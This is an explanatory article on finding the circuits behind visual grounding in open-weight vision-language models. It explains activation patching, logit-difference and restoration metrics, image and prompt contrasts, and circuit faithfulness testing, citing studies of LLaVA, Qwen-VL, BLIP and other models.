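# Finding the circuits behind visual grounding in open-weight vision-language models with activation patching

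## What is visual grounding, and what would count as a circuit for it?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text, so it can answer a question about a photograph. Visual grounding means that the answer depends on what the photograph shows. Benchmarks measure grounding by scoring answers. A smaller body of work, most of it from 2025 and 2026, studies models whose weights anyone can download and looks for the internal parts that make an answer follow the image or fail to.

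Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a banana recoloured blue and asked, "What colour is this banana?" The answer "blue" is grounded if the image caused it. The answer "yellow" is prior-driven because it comes from associations the model learned in training, where bananas are nearly always yellow. An answer can also be premise-driven, meaning that it comes from a claim in the prompt. For example, if a user asks the model to describe "the red banana in the image", it may accept the claim and describe a red banana.

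*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures the third kind using object counts. It first asked three models of about 7 billion parameters how many objects an image contained and, for each model, kept only the images counted correctly. It then asked the model to describe more objects than the image contained, such as four waterlilies when there were three. When the image had two to four objects, the models mostly kept to the true count, though about 20 to 40% of answers repeated the inflated number. Beyond four objects, that share approached 80 to 90%, and one answer described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The false premise can also be about an object that isn't in the image at all. In an example from *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a question presupposed a magazine, and the model chose a newspaper-like region and reported its location.

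These labels all describe what caused an answer, so the wording of the answer often isn't enough to determine which label applies. If a model says a yellow banana is "yellow", the word could come from the pixels or from training, and the answer would be the same either way. Researchers therefore use counterfactual images, which contradict common knowledge. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) use pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. They count a picture for a given model only if the model prefers the expected answer when it receives no image, which establishes the model's prior. As a check on three models, they also replaced the picture with a blank grey one, and nearly all of the image-based answers disappeared.

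A grounded answer can also be wrong. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built Visual CounterFact, a set of 575 recoloured objects, and asked three models two questions about each. When asked about the object in the picture ("What color is this strawberry?"), the models were right for 82 to 84% of the recoloured objects. When asked about that kind of object in general ("What color are most strawberries?"), they were right 84 to 87% of the time with an ordinary picture in view, but only 38 to 47% with a recoloured one. If the picture shows a blue strawberry, answering "blue" to the general question is grounded but wrong, because the answer comes from the image and most strawberries are not blue.

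In counting, by contrast, prior knowledge often overrides the image. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 VLMs on ordinary images and on images where some attribute of a familiar subject had an unusual count. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the unusual ones, and most of the errors gave the usual number. On the mixed set of odd scenes that Vankadaru and DuTell used, models gave the answer shown in the image in 64 to 82% of conflicts, depending on the model. How often VLMs follow the image seems to vary with the attribute, the wording and the model, which is one reason to look at the mechanism.

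The word "grounding" has a second meaning that causes some confusion. When Qwen (2025), in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, lists visual grounding among its model's abilities, it means locating things: given a phrase, the model returns a box around the region that the phrase refers to. Pointing and answering can come apart, at least in principle. A model could draw a correct box around the blue banana and still call it yellow. They may nonetheless share machinery. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, found parts of VLMs using only the pointing task, disabled them, and saw errors in question answering too. Here "grounding" means answering from the image unless the text says otherwise. (Some authors stretch the word further. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, speak of "prior grounding" for answers from stored knowledge,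 which in the present vocabulary are prior-driven.)

### From pixels to image tokens

Most VLMs in this literature join two networks that began life separately, an image encoder and a text-only language model. The original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, is the plainest example. Its encoder is a vision transformer from CLIP, a system that learned to match pictures with captions. The encoder cuts the image $X_v$ into square patches and turns them into a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v = g(X_v)$. A projector, in this case a single matrix $W$, then converts each feature vector into a vector of the same length as the ones that stand for words:

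$$H_v = W Z_v$$

The model places these vectors in the same sequence as the text vectors, and the positions that hold them are called image tokens. The name is a little misleading, since a text token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, while most image tokens are lists of numbers with no word attached.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. An image of 896 by 896 pixels is split into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Pooling reduces these to 256 image tokens, each a vector of 2,560 numbers. The image tokens and the text then pass through the 34 layers of the language backbone, the language model that reads both and writes the answer. So the backbone receives the blue of the banana somewhere in a few dozen of those 256 vectors, already mixed with whatever the encoder computed about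 shape and surroundings.

Other designs change the route:

| Model | Image encoder | Connector | Where the image enters the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP vision transformer | small MLP | image tokens at the input |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | MLP | image tokens at the input |
| Gemma 3 | SigLIP | pooling to 256 tokens | image tokens at the input |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP-2 | two-layer MLP, four features to one token | image tokens at the input, plus additions in the first three layers |
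| Gemma 4 12B | none | one matrix applied to raw patches | image tokens at the input |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | CLIP-style vision transformer | projection | 8 cross-attention layers out of 40 |
| BLIP | vision transformer | none | a cross-attention layer in every text block |

The models in the last two rows use cross-attention to read the image. In BLIP, each block of the text network has an extra layer used only to fetch information from the encoded image (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022, *BLIP*). Llama-3.2-Vision has fewer such layers, eight of its forty by the count in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) contrasts Llama-3.2, where the image supplies the keys and values of the cross-attention layers, with InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision,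 where the image is added to the prompt. The difference matters for finding circuits because a cross-attention layer has one known source, so cutting it cuts off visual information. In a LLaVA-style model, the same head can read image tokens on one occasion and words on another, so its role has to be found by experiment.

Qwen3-VL uses a scheme called DeepStack, in which image information enters the backbone at several points. Besides the image tokens at the input, the model takes features from three intermediate depths of the encoder and adds them to the image positions in the first three backbone layers. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) fed different versions of a photograph to different entry points, with one object recoloured in only one version. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring the object only at the later entry points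 changed 63% of the answers about it, while recolouring it only at the input changed 5%. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, recolouring it at the input changed 65 to 74% of answers, and recolouring it at the later entry points changed none. Models that share the DeepStack design can evidently rely on different entry points, so an architecture diagram is a poor guide to where the decisive evidence enters.

Gemma 4 12B has no encoder. It takes patches of 48 by 48 pixels in three colour channels, 6,912 numbers each, and projects them straight into the backbone with one matrix multiplication (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). To find what does the encoder's job instead, Harwath, Raj and colleagues compared the image-token vectors at each layer when the same picture came with no caption, a matching caption or a wrong one (*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, 2026). The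 vectors hardly changed with the caption through the first 12 of the 48 layers, then diverged quickly. The early layers of the backbone had in effect become an encoder. The division between a "vision part" and a "language part" comes from how engineers assemble most VLMs, and training can change where it falls.

### Inside the language backbone

The backbone is a stack of layers, and at every position in the sequence it maintains a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer adds to that vector. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

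$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_h a_{i,h}^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a_{i,h}^{(l)}$ is the output of attention head $h$ and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the layer's MLP.

An attention head moves information between positions. For position $i$, it computes a weight for every position it may read, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at $i$. The MLP reads only the vector at its own position and transforms it. So in a LLaVA-style model, information that the banana is blue can reach a text position only through attention heads. An MLP at that position can retrieve the learned association between bananas and yellow, or amplify colour information that has already arrived there.

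Token order also constrains the route. Text tokens can attend only to what comes before them. If the image precedes the question, the question can't influence the image tokens anywhere in the backbone, so the relevant part of the image is selected only when later tokens attend to it. Some models differ from this pattern. Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to each other in both directions, and Gemma 4 12B normally puts the text before the image.

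The model produces its answer at the last position of the prompt, where the backbone multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. This yields a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Most experiments track the logit difference, here the score for "blue" minus the score for "yellow". A positive difference means that the model leans towards the image, a negative one means that it leans towards the prior, and the size shows how strongly. Answers can be several tokens long, but comparing only the first tokens appears to be safe in most cases. Vankadaru and DuTell found that the first-token difference predicted the model's full preference almost perfectly on eight of the nine models they measured. The exception was Fuyu, whose tokenizer merges words.

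The logit lens applies the final normalisation $\sigma$ and the output matrix $W_U$ to the stream at an intermediate layer $l$, and reads off the scores $W_U\,\sigma(x^{(l)})$ as if the network had stopped there. This gives a tentative answer for each layer. Golovanevsky and colleagues used it on LLaVA-NeXT with recoloured objects and questions about what is usual. The typical colour gained probability in the middle-to-late layers, and then the colour in the image overtook it near the end. On colour questions, which of the two colours was more probable changed at least once for 58% of the samples in LLaVA-NeXT, 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro.

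A curve like that is suggestive, but it is easy to read too much into it. The lens can only detect information that is already in the format of the output vocabulary, so it misses the colour if a layer carries it in a form that later layers have yet to translate. The curve also doesn't show which heads or MLPs caused the change of lead.

### Correlation and intervention

Two older tools have the same gap. An attention map displays the weights that a head assigns to each position, often as a heat map over the picture. If a head's weights concentrate on the banana, the head is reading from that part of the image, but the map doesn't show whether it extracts the colour or whether anything downstream depends on what it extracts. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, point to attention sinks, which are image positions that draw heavy attention but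 carry nothing relevant to the task. In an experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, they ranked heads by how strongly the last prompt token attended to the relevant image region, then stopped the top 100 from reading the image. Blocking random sets of heads in the same layers could do as much damage.

The other tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to recover a property, such as the object's colour, from the model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could recover "blue" from the image tokens of a model that is about to answer "yellow", and its success would not explain what produced the answer. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) cites this weakness as a reason to prefer causal methods.

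A causal method changes something inside the model and measures how the answer changes. In activation patching, we run the model on the yellow banana and on the blue one, then copy the output of a single head from the blue run into the yellow run. If the logit difference moves towards "blue", that output carried colour information that the rest of the network used. We can also delete a head's output, or block the head from attending to the image tokens, and check whether the model still gives the grounded answer.

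Interventions also explain why most of the search takes place in the backbone. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) patched every attention head in three VLMs, one at a time, on questions about directions such as above and below. Several backbone heads restored the correct answer, but no head in the image encoders had a noticeable effect. The encoder still matters, since everything the model receives about the picture passes through it. Its computation is probably spread across many heads, so swapping one changes little. If so, the encoder is a poor place to look for a small set of decisive parts.

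### Why the work needs open weights

All of this requires reading and overwriting vectors in the middle of a computation. Lietzow and colleagues do it with NNsight, a software library that gives access to a model's activations as it runs. With a commercial model behind an interface, experimenters can change only the prompts and images they send, and they get back only answers. Vankadaru and DuTell intervened inside eleven open models, but could run only the behavioural part of their study on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They blurred or cropped the pictures. In one test, the three models kept the image's answer in 83 to 91% of cases when the crop held the surprising object, and in 30 to 51% when it was a random crop of equal size. This is good evidence that the object drives the answer, but it doesn't show which heads are responsible.

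The open model families that recur are LLaVA, Qwen-VL, InternVL, PaliGemma and Gemma. Lietzow and colleagues call Qwen-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma the standard testbed for conflicts between image and knowledge. Convenience is surely part of the reason, since earlier results exist for comparison and the models are small (theirs have 3 to 10 billion parameters). The families also allow some natural experiments. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different image encoders but the same Qwen2 language model, so a head that matters in both probably does so because of the language model. However, the best-studied models are far from the largest. Qwen3-VL goes up to 235 billion parameters, and a mechanism found in a 7-billion-parameter relative may not look the same at that size.

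### What would count as a circuit

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a minimal subset of interconnected components that performs the computations a specific task requires.

The task has to be narrow, with a fixed form of question and a short answer. Naming the colour of an object in a picture meets this requirement, but "grounding" as a whole does not, and a circuit for colour is at first only evidence about colour. The choice of comparison matters as much as the subject of the task. Lietzow and colleagues keep the picture fixed and vary the question, asking either what colour the object is here or what colour it usually is. This picks out the parts of the model that determine which of the two colours it reports. Liu and colleagues keep the question fixed and corrupt the image tokens, which picks out parts that carry visual information.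 Both groups are looking for the mechanism of grounding, but they may not find the same heads.

The subset must be small and still perform the task. The usual measure is faithfulness, the share of the model's task performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Nikankin and colleagues accept the smallest circuit that scores above 80%. Passing this test shows that the circuit is sufficient, but not that the model needs it. Kadir and Sonntag explain that a set of heads may be able to change the answer even though the model does not normally rely on it, or the model may need the heads even though, because of redundancy, they cannot redirect the answer on their own.

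"Interconnected" is the hardest requirement to meet. Much of the literature scores components one at a time and reports the high scorers, without showing how they connect. Papers also differ in the size of the components they study. Liu and colleagues treat a layer's whole attention block or whole MLP as one component. For Lietzow and colleagues, a component can be a single attention head, and Nikankin and colleagues go down to individual MLP neurons at particular positions. Two groups can therefore report circuits in the same model that are hard to compare.

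A convincing colour circuit would be a set of heads and MLPs that still produces "blue" for the blue banana when the rest of the network is disabled. Removing the set would stop the model from naming the colour correctly, while removing the same number of other components from the same layers would not. Researchers would also have traced how colour information travels through the set from the image tokens to the last position. The circuit would have to meet the same criteria for a yellow banana, where image and prior agree. Otherwise, it might only handle conflicts between the two and play no part when the model processes images of ordinary fruit.

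## How does activation patching work when the input is an image?

To find the members of such a colour circuit, we need to test one part of the model at a time while the rest runs as usual. Activation patching does this by copying an internal vector from a run on one input into a run on another. The technique comes from research on text-only models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that it is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. The arithmetic is the same for images, but making the two inputs differ is harder because a photograph has no words to swap, and choosing where to patch is harder because an image fills hundreds of positions.

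### The procedure

Suppose the two images are the blue banana and an ordinary yellow one, both paired with the question "What colour is this banana?", and the component to patch is an attention head that might carry colour information.

1. Source run: give the model the blue banana and record its scores for "blue" and "yellow" as the next word.
2. Target run: give it the yellow banana and record the same two scores.
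3. Cached activation: from the source run, save the vector that the head produced at a chosen position, say the last one in the prompt.
4. Replacement: run the yellow banana again and, when the computation reaches that head, overwrite its output with the saved vector. Every later layer then works with the substitute.
5. Readout: measure how far the scores have moved from the target run towards the source run.

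The experimenter repeats the last three steps for every part being tested, over many pairs of inputs, which takes a lot of compute. LLaVA-NeXT 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing them one by one takes 1,024 patched runs for each example. Liu and colleagues patched only whole attention blocks and whole MLPs, and 1,000 examples still took between 2 and 18 hours per model.

Researchers usually discard examples the model gets wrong. Lietzow and colleagues kept a recoloured picture only if the model named the false colour when asked about the object "here" and the true colour when asked what is usual. That left between 73 and 212 of 467 pictures, depending on the model, so their results come from fewer than half of the original pictures.

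### Turning the scores into a measure

For the banana, the logit difference is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{blue}) - \text{logit}(\text{yellow}).$$

The indirect effect of a part $c$ is the change in logit difference that its patch produces, and the total effect is the whole gap between the two runs:

$$\mathrm{IE}(c) = \mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}(c) - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{target}}, \qquad \mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{LD}_{\text{source}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{target}}.$$

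The restoration score is the ratio of the two:

$$R(c) = \frac{\mathrm{IE}(c)}{\mathrm{TE}} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}(c) - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{source}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{target}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it carried over the entire difference. A negative score means it pushed the answer away from the source run. Some papers subtract the two logits in the opposite order, but the sign cancels in the ratio.

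The flip rate counts changed answers. Over $N$ examples, with $t_i$ the model's top word in the target run and $\hat{t}_i^{\,c}$ its top word after the patch,

$$F(c) = \frac{\text{number of examples in which } \hat{t}_i^{\,c} \text{ differs from } t_i}{N}.$$

In an invented example, the blue banana gives a logit difference of +4 and the yellow banana gives −2. Copying one head's output from the blue run into the yellow run raises the difference to +1. The indirect effect is 1 − (−2) = 3, the total effect is 4 − (−2) = 6, and the restoration score is 3/6 = 0.5. The sign has changed, so the model now answers "blue" unless some third word outscores both. A head with a restoration score of 0.3 would have raised the difference only to −0.2, so the answer would still be "yellow" and the flip rate would not reflect the head's effect.

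Some studies, such as *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026), use the probability of the source answer instead of the logit difference. This choice can change the restoration score substantially. If "blue" and "yellow" were the only possible words, the three runs above would give "blue" probabilities of 0.98, 0.12 and 0.73, and the restoration score would be 0.71 instead of 0.5. The scores differ because probability compresses differences near 0 and 1 and exaggerates those in the middle.

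It can also miss parts that work against the source answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 small, which had to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. One attention head is known to lower the right name's score on this task. In the corrupted run, that name already had a probability of only 0.03, so the head could lower it by at most 0.03 and was detected only with the logit difference. The same problem arises with the yellow banana, where "blue" has almost no probability left for a suppressing head to remove. Salazar and colleagues also clip their scores to between 0 and 1 because the ratio becomes unstable when the two runs are close together. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it hides suppressing parts altogether.

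The logit difference can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe. It rises when the source answer's logit rises, but also when the target answer's logit falls. Suppose a patch only disrupts the yellow run, so that "blue" and "yellow" have equal logits. The difference goes from −2 to 0 and the restoration score is 0.33, although the patch has transferred no information about blue. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

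### Patching in the other direction

Now suppose we copy the same head's output from the yellow run into the blue run. The source is at −2, the target is at +4, and the patched run comes out at, say, +3. The restoration score is (3 − 4)/(−2 − 4), or about 0.17, and the model still answers "blue". The head now looks a third as important as before.

Both numbers can be right because they measure different effects. Patching blue into yellow tests whether the head's output is enough to introduce "blue" into a run that lacks it, while the reverse patch tests whether the blue run needs that output. If several heads carry the colour, replacing the output of one may not remove "blue" from the run.

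Heimersheim and Nanda call the restoring direction "denoising" and the breaking direction "noising", even when no random noise is added. They use logic gates to show how searching in only one direction can miss parts of a circuit. Suppose naming the colour requires two heads, one that locates the banana and one that reads the colour there. Breaking either head ruins the answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it. If instead either head can supply the colour without the other, restoring one recovers the answer and breaking one has no effect.

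Results on real models can differ just as sharply between the two patching directions. Lietzow and colleagues patched LLaVA-NeXT, which has 32 layers, between a run with the "here" question and a run with the "usually" question. Copying the residual stream at the last position from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed half of the answers by layer 12. In the other direction, copying didn't change half of the answers until layer 31.

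### Four ways to make the runs differ

Patching can only find parts whose activations differ between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the parts that deal with the person but misses any that register that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. Likewise, patching between images of a blue and a yellow banana can't find the parts that recognise a question about colour.

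Work on VLMs uses four contrasts:

| How the two runs differ | What a patch can pick out | What it can't pick out |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the image tokens | parts that pass on visual information needed for the answer | which information they pass on: colour, shape or mere presence |
| Two images that differ in one concept | parts that carry that concept | parts that behave alike for both images |
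| A counterfactual image and the original | parts that carry the altered attribute | whether a part reads the attribute or reacts to its clash with the prior |
| The same image with a different prompt | parts that determine which source the answer follows | parts that read the image in the same way under both prompts |

#### Noise

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) introduced the first causal tracing tool for a VLM, which used noise. They adapted a method that other researchers had used to trace factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They applied it to BLIP, which has a question encoder that processes the image through cross-attention and a decoder that generates the answer. They tested it with the colour questions in COCO-QA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, because BLIP answered 80% of them correctly. BLIP scored 26% on location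 and 3% on counting, partly because its answers had the wrong format.

For the corrupted run, they multiplied the embeddings of all 577 image patches by random noise centred on 1. They then restored the clean state at one layer and one word of the question at a time, and did the same in the decoder. They had to judge how strong to make the noise, because too little leaves nothing to restore and too much means that restoring any single state has no effect. They tried values from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5.

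Averaged over 200 images, restoration was concentrated in the last of the question encoder's twelve layers and the last three of the decoder's. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process image and question separately until the end, or that the final layers might override earlier ones that still have some weak influence. Another possibility, given BLIP's design, is that later layers undo the repair. Every block of the question encoder reads the image again, so after a patch at layer 3, the next eight layers still read the corrupted image. This can't fully explain the result, though, because a later study of BLIP found strong effects in the middle layers when it used a different kind of corruption.

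In the same year, Zhang and Nanda gave reasons to distrust noise. They compared adding noise with swapping a key word for a similar one (the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, say) in language models of up to 6 billion parameters. When they looked for the MLPs behind factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while word swaps produced a much weaker one. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. On the two-names task in GPT-2 small, the two methods identified different sets of heads.

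The attention weights also give some evidence about the cause. On ordinary sentences, the heads that copy the right name give it an average attention weight of 0.58. After a word swap, they attend to the other name in the same way. After noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads that steers them recovered the right answer fully after a swap but only about half as well after noise. So noise seems both to delete the relevant fact and to put the model in a state that never occurred in training, where its parts may not work as usual.

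Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They claim only that results from noise could be illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, the word swaps gave sharper peaks than noise did. Later VLM papers sometimes cite them for the stronger claim that results from noise are illusory.

Patching with corrupted images can reveal a backup route that a VLM doesn't use on ordinary images. Salazar and colleagues patched Qwen3-VL-4B between pairs of intact images and found that when the model names an object, the answer passes directly from the image tokens to the last position. Patching the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. When they disrupted the direct route, by patching with corrupted inputs or by blocking attention, the information travelled through the question's tokens instead and the model still performed the task.

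Researchers still use noise, partly because it works with any image and doesn't require a second, matching image. Liu and colleagues add noise with three times the standard deviation of the clean image tokens, which reduces accuracy on yes/no questions to chance. They then suppress the parts of the model they found and check whether its errors change, so their conclusions don't depend on the noisy runs alone.

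#### Image pairs, and what NOTICE found

The visual counterpart of a word swap is a second photograph that differs in one concept. Golovanevsky and colleagues introduced such "semantic image pairs" in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, which they released in 2024 and published at the NAACL conference in 2025. NOTICE is also the name of their method. They applied it to BLIP and to LLaVA-1.5-7B, with pairs from three datasets:

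- SVO-Probes labels each picture with a subject, a verb and an object. A pair differs in one of the three, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass.
- MIT-States labels objects with their states, so a pair can show the same kind of building, once modern and once not.
- Facial Expressions consists of black-and-white photographs of faces showing seven emotions.

Each pair was turned into a question with two options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" A separate set of runs kept the image unchanged and corrupted the text by replacing both options with wrong ones of the same length in tokens.

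When the images were corrupted using image pairs, patching the MLPs showed effects in the early and middle layers of both models, whereas with noise only the last layer stood out, much as Palit and colleagues had found. As a further check, an image generator repainted one element of a picture, for instance turning the sand under a seated man into a chair, and the results resembled those from the curated pairs.

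I would give that last check more weight than their other argument, that the method must be working because it finds the middle layers, which are known to matter in language models. That argument assumes part of what the experiment was meant to establish. Nobody knows which layers actually matter in BLIP, and image pairs have faults too. The puppy and the goat are in different photographs, with different lawns and poses, and any part of the model that responds to those differences can show up in the results.

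Next, Golovanevsky and colleagues patched individual heads and looked for "universal" ones, whose effect on the logit difference was at least two standard deviations above average across the tasks. BLIP had three, all in its cross-attention layers. Head 3 of layer 5 was universal when they corrupted the image, head 11 of layer 0 when they corrupted the text, and head 0 of layer 3 in both cases. For LLaVA, the published table lists twelve universal heads for image corruption, two for text corruption and seven for both.

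The LLaVA list doesn't look very stable. The 2024 preprint also names seven universal heads in LLaVA, but only three of them are among the published seven that matter for both image and text, even though the two versions describe the head analysis in nearly the same words. The threshold is relative to the average head, so it will tend to select some heads even if none has much influence.

The paper used attention maps to work out what the heads do. In BLIP, head 0 in layer 3 attended to the part of the image that matched a word, and for emotions it attended to the mouth. Head 3 in layer 5 attended away from the named object. Head 11 in layer 0 spread its attention evenly, away from the attention sinks. The paper calls this outlier suppression, and it was the only function of the universal heads in LLaVA. The paper concludes that cross-attention heads in BLIP perform image grounding and that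 self-attention heads in LLaVA do not.

The evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion about LLaVA. Patching showed that the heads affect the answer, but the claim about their function comes from attention maps and shares their weaknesses. For LLaVA, the maps covered the heads that mattered for both image and text, but left out the twelve that mattered only for images, which are the first place to look for grounding. The maps also showed attention only from the end of the "Assistant:" label, just before the answer, so they would not reveal a head that moves the colour to a word in the question. Vankadaru and DuTell have since reported heads in LLaVA models that write the image's answer into the final position.

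#### Counterfactual images

Recolouring an object avoids most of the mismatch between two photographs. The banana stays in the same place, so image token 140 covers the same bit of peel in both runs, and a patch at that position replaces its activation with one from the same part of the image. The same idea works for other properties. For questions about left and right, Salazar and colleagues flip the photograph horizontally. They also use synthetic scenes of coloured shapes, where they can change one property and keep the rest fixed.

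Both images need the same dimensions because some models cut larger pictures into more tokens. The edit must also remain after the model preprocesses the image. Vankadaru and DuTell found that blurring a full-size picture had almost no effect on three models that shrink every image to 336 or 224 pixels, because shrinking removed most of the difference between the blurred and sharp versions. The effect appeared when they blurred the image after resizing it.

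A less obvious flaw in comparing the blue banana with the yellow one is that the images differ not only in colour but also in whether they contradict the model's prior that bananas are yellow. A head that detects this contradiction could score well even if it doesn't represent blue. Comparing a blue banana with a green one would remove that difference, since both contradict the prior.

#### The same image with a different prompt

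Lietzow and colleagues hold the image fixed and change "here" to "usually" in the question. If the image comes first and image tokens can't attend to later text, the image tokens have the same activations in both runs at every layer, so patching image positions would have no effect. This contrast can detect whatever makes the model report one colour or the other, but not how colour gets into the image tokens. The two prompts must also contain the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

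Repeating the experiment with the prompt fixed and the image changed shows how much the results depend on the contrast. Both versions pointed to the second half of the network, and 61% of the heads selected by the image contrast were also selected by the prompt contrast. Despite this overlap, the two sets had very different effects in Qwen-VL 3B. Disabling the main prompt-contrast heads changed 85% of prior-driven answers and 1% of grounded ones, while disabling the main image-contrast heads changed 1% of prior-driven answers and 41% of grounded ones. PaliGemma 3B did not show this clean reversal, since disabling its main image-contrast heads changed more prior-driven answers (36%) than grounded ones (17%).

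Running only one of these experiments on Qwen-VL 3B could have given a one-sided picture of the model. Lietzow and colleagues suggest crossing the two contrasts, pairing each prompt with each image, to isolate the parts of the model that respond specifically to the conflict.

### What to patch, and at which positions

Patching the residual stream replaces everything that has accumulated at a position up to a given layer. This shows by which layer the decisive information has arrived there, but not which heads or MLPs added it. Patching the output of one head or MLP tests that component's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller components.

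Even when single heads are patched, a late head's high score can reflect what earlier parts of the model computed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head, which copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron, which recognises the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", so the head seems irrelevant. In a VLM, a late head that writes "blue" could likewise get a full score even if other heads had retrieved the colour. Path patching addresses this by letting a patch affect only one chosen later part, which shows whether the two parts are directly connected.

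Researchers sometimes patch several neighbouring layers at once when single layers show little effect. In Zhang and Nanda's tests, the peak effect of patching layers together was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects, so such a result can be attributed only to the group of layers.

Choosing which positions to patch is harder for images than for text. The fact of interest enters a sentence about the Eiffel Tower at a few known tokens, but in a photograph it may be spread over dozens of image tokens, and from there it moves to the question and to the last position. Salazar and colleagues therefore patch whole groups: all the image tokens, all the question's tokens, or the last token alone. Doing this layer by layer shows at which layers each group holds the information that determines the answer. Lietzow and colleagues patch only the last position, and they acknowledge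 that this may underestimate the importance of parts of the model that act earlier in the sequence.

We can also patch too much. If the image enters only at the input and we replace the residual stream at every position of any one layer, all later layers receive exactly what they received in the source run, so the next word must be the same as in that run. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) shows examples in which patching the full sequence from an ordinary picture into its recoloured version changes the answer back to the usual colour. On its own, such a change confirms that the patch worked but doesn't show that the chosen layer is special.

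The rule fails for models in which the image enters more than once, such as Qwen3-VL, BLIP and Llama-3.2-Vision, because layers after the patch can reintroduce the target image. Llama-3.2-Vision also has no image tokens in its residual stream, so there are no image positions to patch. An experimenter has to corrupt the encoded image instead and patch either the cross-attention layers or the text positions.

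Liu and colleagues wrote separate adapters for Qwen, LLaVA, InternVL and Llama to handle such differences. The Llama model is a useful check on the method because its backbone can get visual information only through its eight cross-attention layers. Patching did link correct answers most strongly to one of those layers.

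## How is a candidate circuit tested?

Patching gives every head and MLP its own score, but a list of scores is not yet a circuit. Researchers still have to decide how many parts to keep, then check that the kept parts can do the task together. Nikankin and colleagues did this in three VLMs, for tasks such as counting objects and naming the colour of an object at a given place in a scene:

1. They split the questions into one set for finding the circuit and another for testing it.
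2. They paired each question in the first set with a random one that had a different answer. They then scored every part by how much the logit difference would change if the part took its value from the paired question.
3. They averaged the scores, ranked the parts and kept the top share, starting at 0.1%.
4. On the second set, they ablated everything outside that share and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained.
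5. They repeated the test with larger shares until the circuit passed.

The image circuits that passed contained 15% of the parts on average. Each MLP neuron at each position counted as a separate part, so these circuits are far too large to draw as a diagram.

### Estimating thousands of patches at once

The second step would take an impossible amount of compute if each score needed its own run. Even GPT-2 small, an old and tiny text model, has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLPs, by the count that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) give in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut in the post *Attribution Patching* (2023). It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes when an activation changes slightly. If $a_T$ is a part's activation in the target run and $a_S$ its activation in the source run, the estimated effect of the patch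 is

$$\mathrm{IE}(c) \approx (a_S - a_T)\cdot\left.\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{target run}}$$

A run on each input and one backward pass give this estimate for every part in the model.

The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes at a constant rate from $a_T$ to $a_S$, which often isn't true. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with exact patches and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates about twice as large as the real effects.

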